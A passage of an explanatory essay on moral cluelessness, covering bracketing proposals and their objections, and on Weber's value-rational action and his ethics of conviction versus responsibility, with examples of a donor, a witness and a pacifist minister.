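Greaves doubts that permission to choose either captures what is troubling about the choice. A donkey between two equally good bales of hay can eat either without worrying, but the donor thinks that one of his gifts may be far worse than the other. She also considers a rule that permits neither gift and one that gives no definite answer about whether a gift is permissible. She finds the rule with no definite answer the most promising of the three, but is unsure how much the problem matters. Choosing a degree, taking a job and having children all involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, and people who are paralysed by every such choice seem to her ill rather than unusually rational.

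### Replies to complex cluelessness

Kollin and colleagues propose that the donor ignore, or "bracket", the people for whom he can't tell which gift is better. Since he can't tell which is better for future generations, he should consider only the two children. Together they gain more from nets, so he should buy nets.

The simplest version of this proposal considers people one at a time, and it can go badly wrong. Suppose plan A gives 1 unit of good to Ann and 10 to either Ben or Carol, while plan B gives nothing to Ann and 20 to either Ben or Carol. If plan A would help Ben, plan B would help Carol, and vice versa. The donor has no idea which of them each plan would help, so he can't tell which plan is better for Ben or which is better for Carol. If he ignores them both, he will choose plan A for Ann's sake, although plan B always does 20 units of good and plan A only 11. Kollin and colleagues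 therefore prefer to look for the largest groups for which he can tell which plan is better. He can tell that plan B is better for all three people taken together, so he chooses it.

Both versions can rank three options in a circle, each better than the next. Kollin and colleagues propose a rule for sequences of choices that stops the donor from trading his way round to something worse. Another difficulty comes from Lenman's original point. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially, describes the one-at-a-time version as a person-centred response to cluelessness. But if an act changes who is born, it is hard to say whether it is better *for* someone who would not otherwise exist. Kollin and colleagues suggest counting the good in each region of space and time instead.

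Bracketing may be a sensible way to choose, but it doesn't test the choice against the donor's end. If he wants the world to go as well as possible, he still has no idea whether the nets will help overall. Bracketing only gives him a reason to act on the part of that end he can observe.

Other philosophers think we know more about the far future than this. According to Kollin and colleagues, Greaves and William MacAskill don't think any reasonable range of estimates would undermine the case for trying to improve it. Kollin and colleagues reply, following Simon Friederich, that such efforts can easily backfire. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone make a biological weapon.

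*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* (2026), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that if we were clueless about every choice, we couldn't justify learning more. Learning more would help the donor in the example. If research showed that nets raise the probability of using up resources to no more than 0.35, he should buy nets. A sceptic will reply that the research also has unknown long-run effects.

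One could also stop counting an effect as a consequence of an act when another person's free choice comes between them. The MIT notes point out that this would block Lenman's argument but may miss what consequentialists care about. Our reasons to relieve a famine don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it.

The far future could still be worth caring about even if we are clueless about how our actions affect it. Dorsey (2012) argues in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* that Lenman's argument should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a real world. A forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that we have to settle what matters before we ask whether we can reliably track it. Both replies defend caring about the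 far future without explaining how to act on that concern. Tremlett and Aldred's *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (June 2026) offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive criticism.

### Acts done for their own worth

The man who wants salvation and the donor who wants a better world both aim at a result. The German sociologist Max Weber pointed out that people also act for reasons that don't depend on the result. In *Economy and Society*, he calls an action "instrumentally rational" if a person chooses it for what he expects it to achieve, and "value-rational" if he chooses it because he consciously believes it is worthwhile in itself, whatever its prospects of success. The value may be ethical, aesthetic or religious. Someone who gives to the poor to save his soul acts instrumentally, even though nobody can check whether he succeeds. If he gave because he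 thought generosity worthwhile in itself, his action would be value-rational.

Suppose a witness tells the truth in court because she values honesty for its own sake, but the jury disbelieves her and convicts an innocent man. If she had testified only to get him acquitted, her means would have failed. But she testified because she thought she should be honest, so the verdict doesn't show that she made a mistake. In the model of choice, her utility function gives a high value to telling the truth, and she can know that she has told it without any belief about what the jury will do.

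She can still be mistaken about whether she was honest. She may have answered every question accurately but left out something she knew would change the jury's mind. If honesty rules out misleading people, we can show her the mistake by comparing what she said with what she knew. Similarly, a man who gives up meat for Lent and eats a soup, not knowing it contains beef, has failed to do what he valued, much as Williams's man failed to drink gin. These checks concern the act itself, not its consequences. They also require some agreement about what the value demands, since the witness may reply that honesty only forbids saying false things.

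Weber noticed that means tend to turn into ends, so a check on consequences can stop applying to a practice that looks the same as before. People may begin a rain dance because they think it brings rain, and they could learn from weather records that it doesn't. If their grandchildren think the dance is worth performing whether or not it rains, those records give them no reason to stop.

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919, Weber contrasts two ways of judging one's own conduct. A person who follows an ethic of conviction does what she thinks right and, in Weber's religious example, "leaves the results with the Lord". A person who follows an ethic of responsibility has to answer for the foreseeable results of her actions. Weber denies that people of conviction are simply irresponsible, or that people who answer for results have no principles.

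A pacifist minister might have to decide whether to send weapons to an ally under attack. If she follows an ethic of conviction, she will refuse, and the ally's defeat will not show that she was wrong. She would fail by her own standard if she sent the weapons under another name. If she follows an ethic of responsibility, she has to estimate how many people will die if she refuses and how many if she agrees, and those estimates may be badly wrong.

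Because Weber asks her to answer only for foreseeable results, she doesn't have to worry that her decision will change who is born in the twenty-second century. But she may foresee that the weapons could shorten the war or spread it to other countries, and have no idea how to weigh these possibilities. Under an ethic of conviction, she would know what to do, but if she also wants fewer people to die, she still won't know whether refusing will achieve that.
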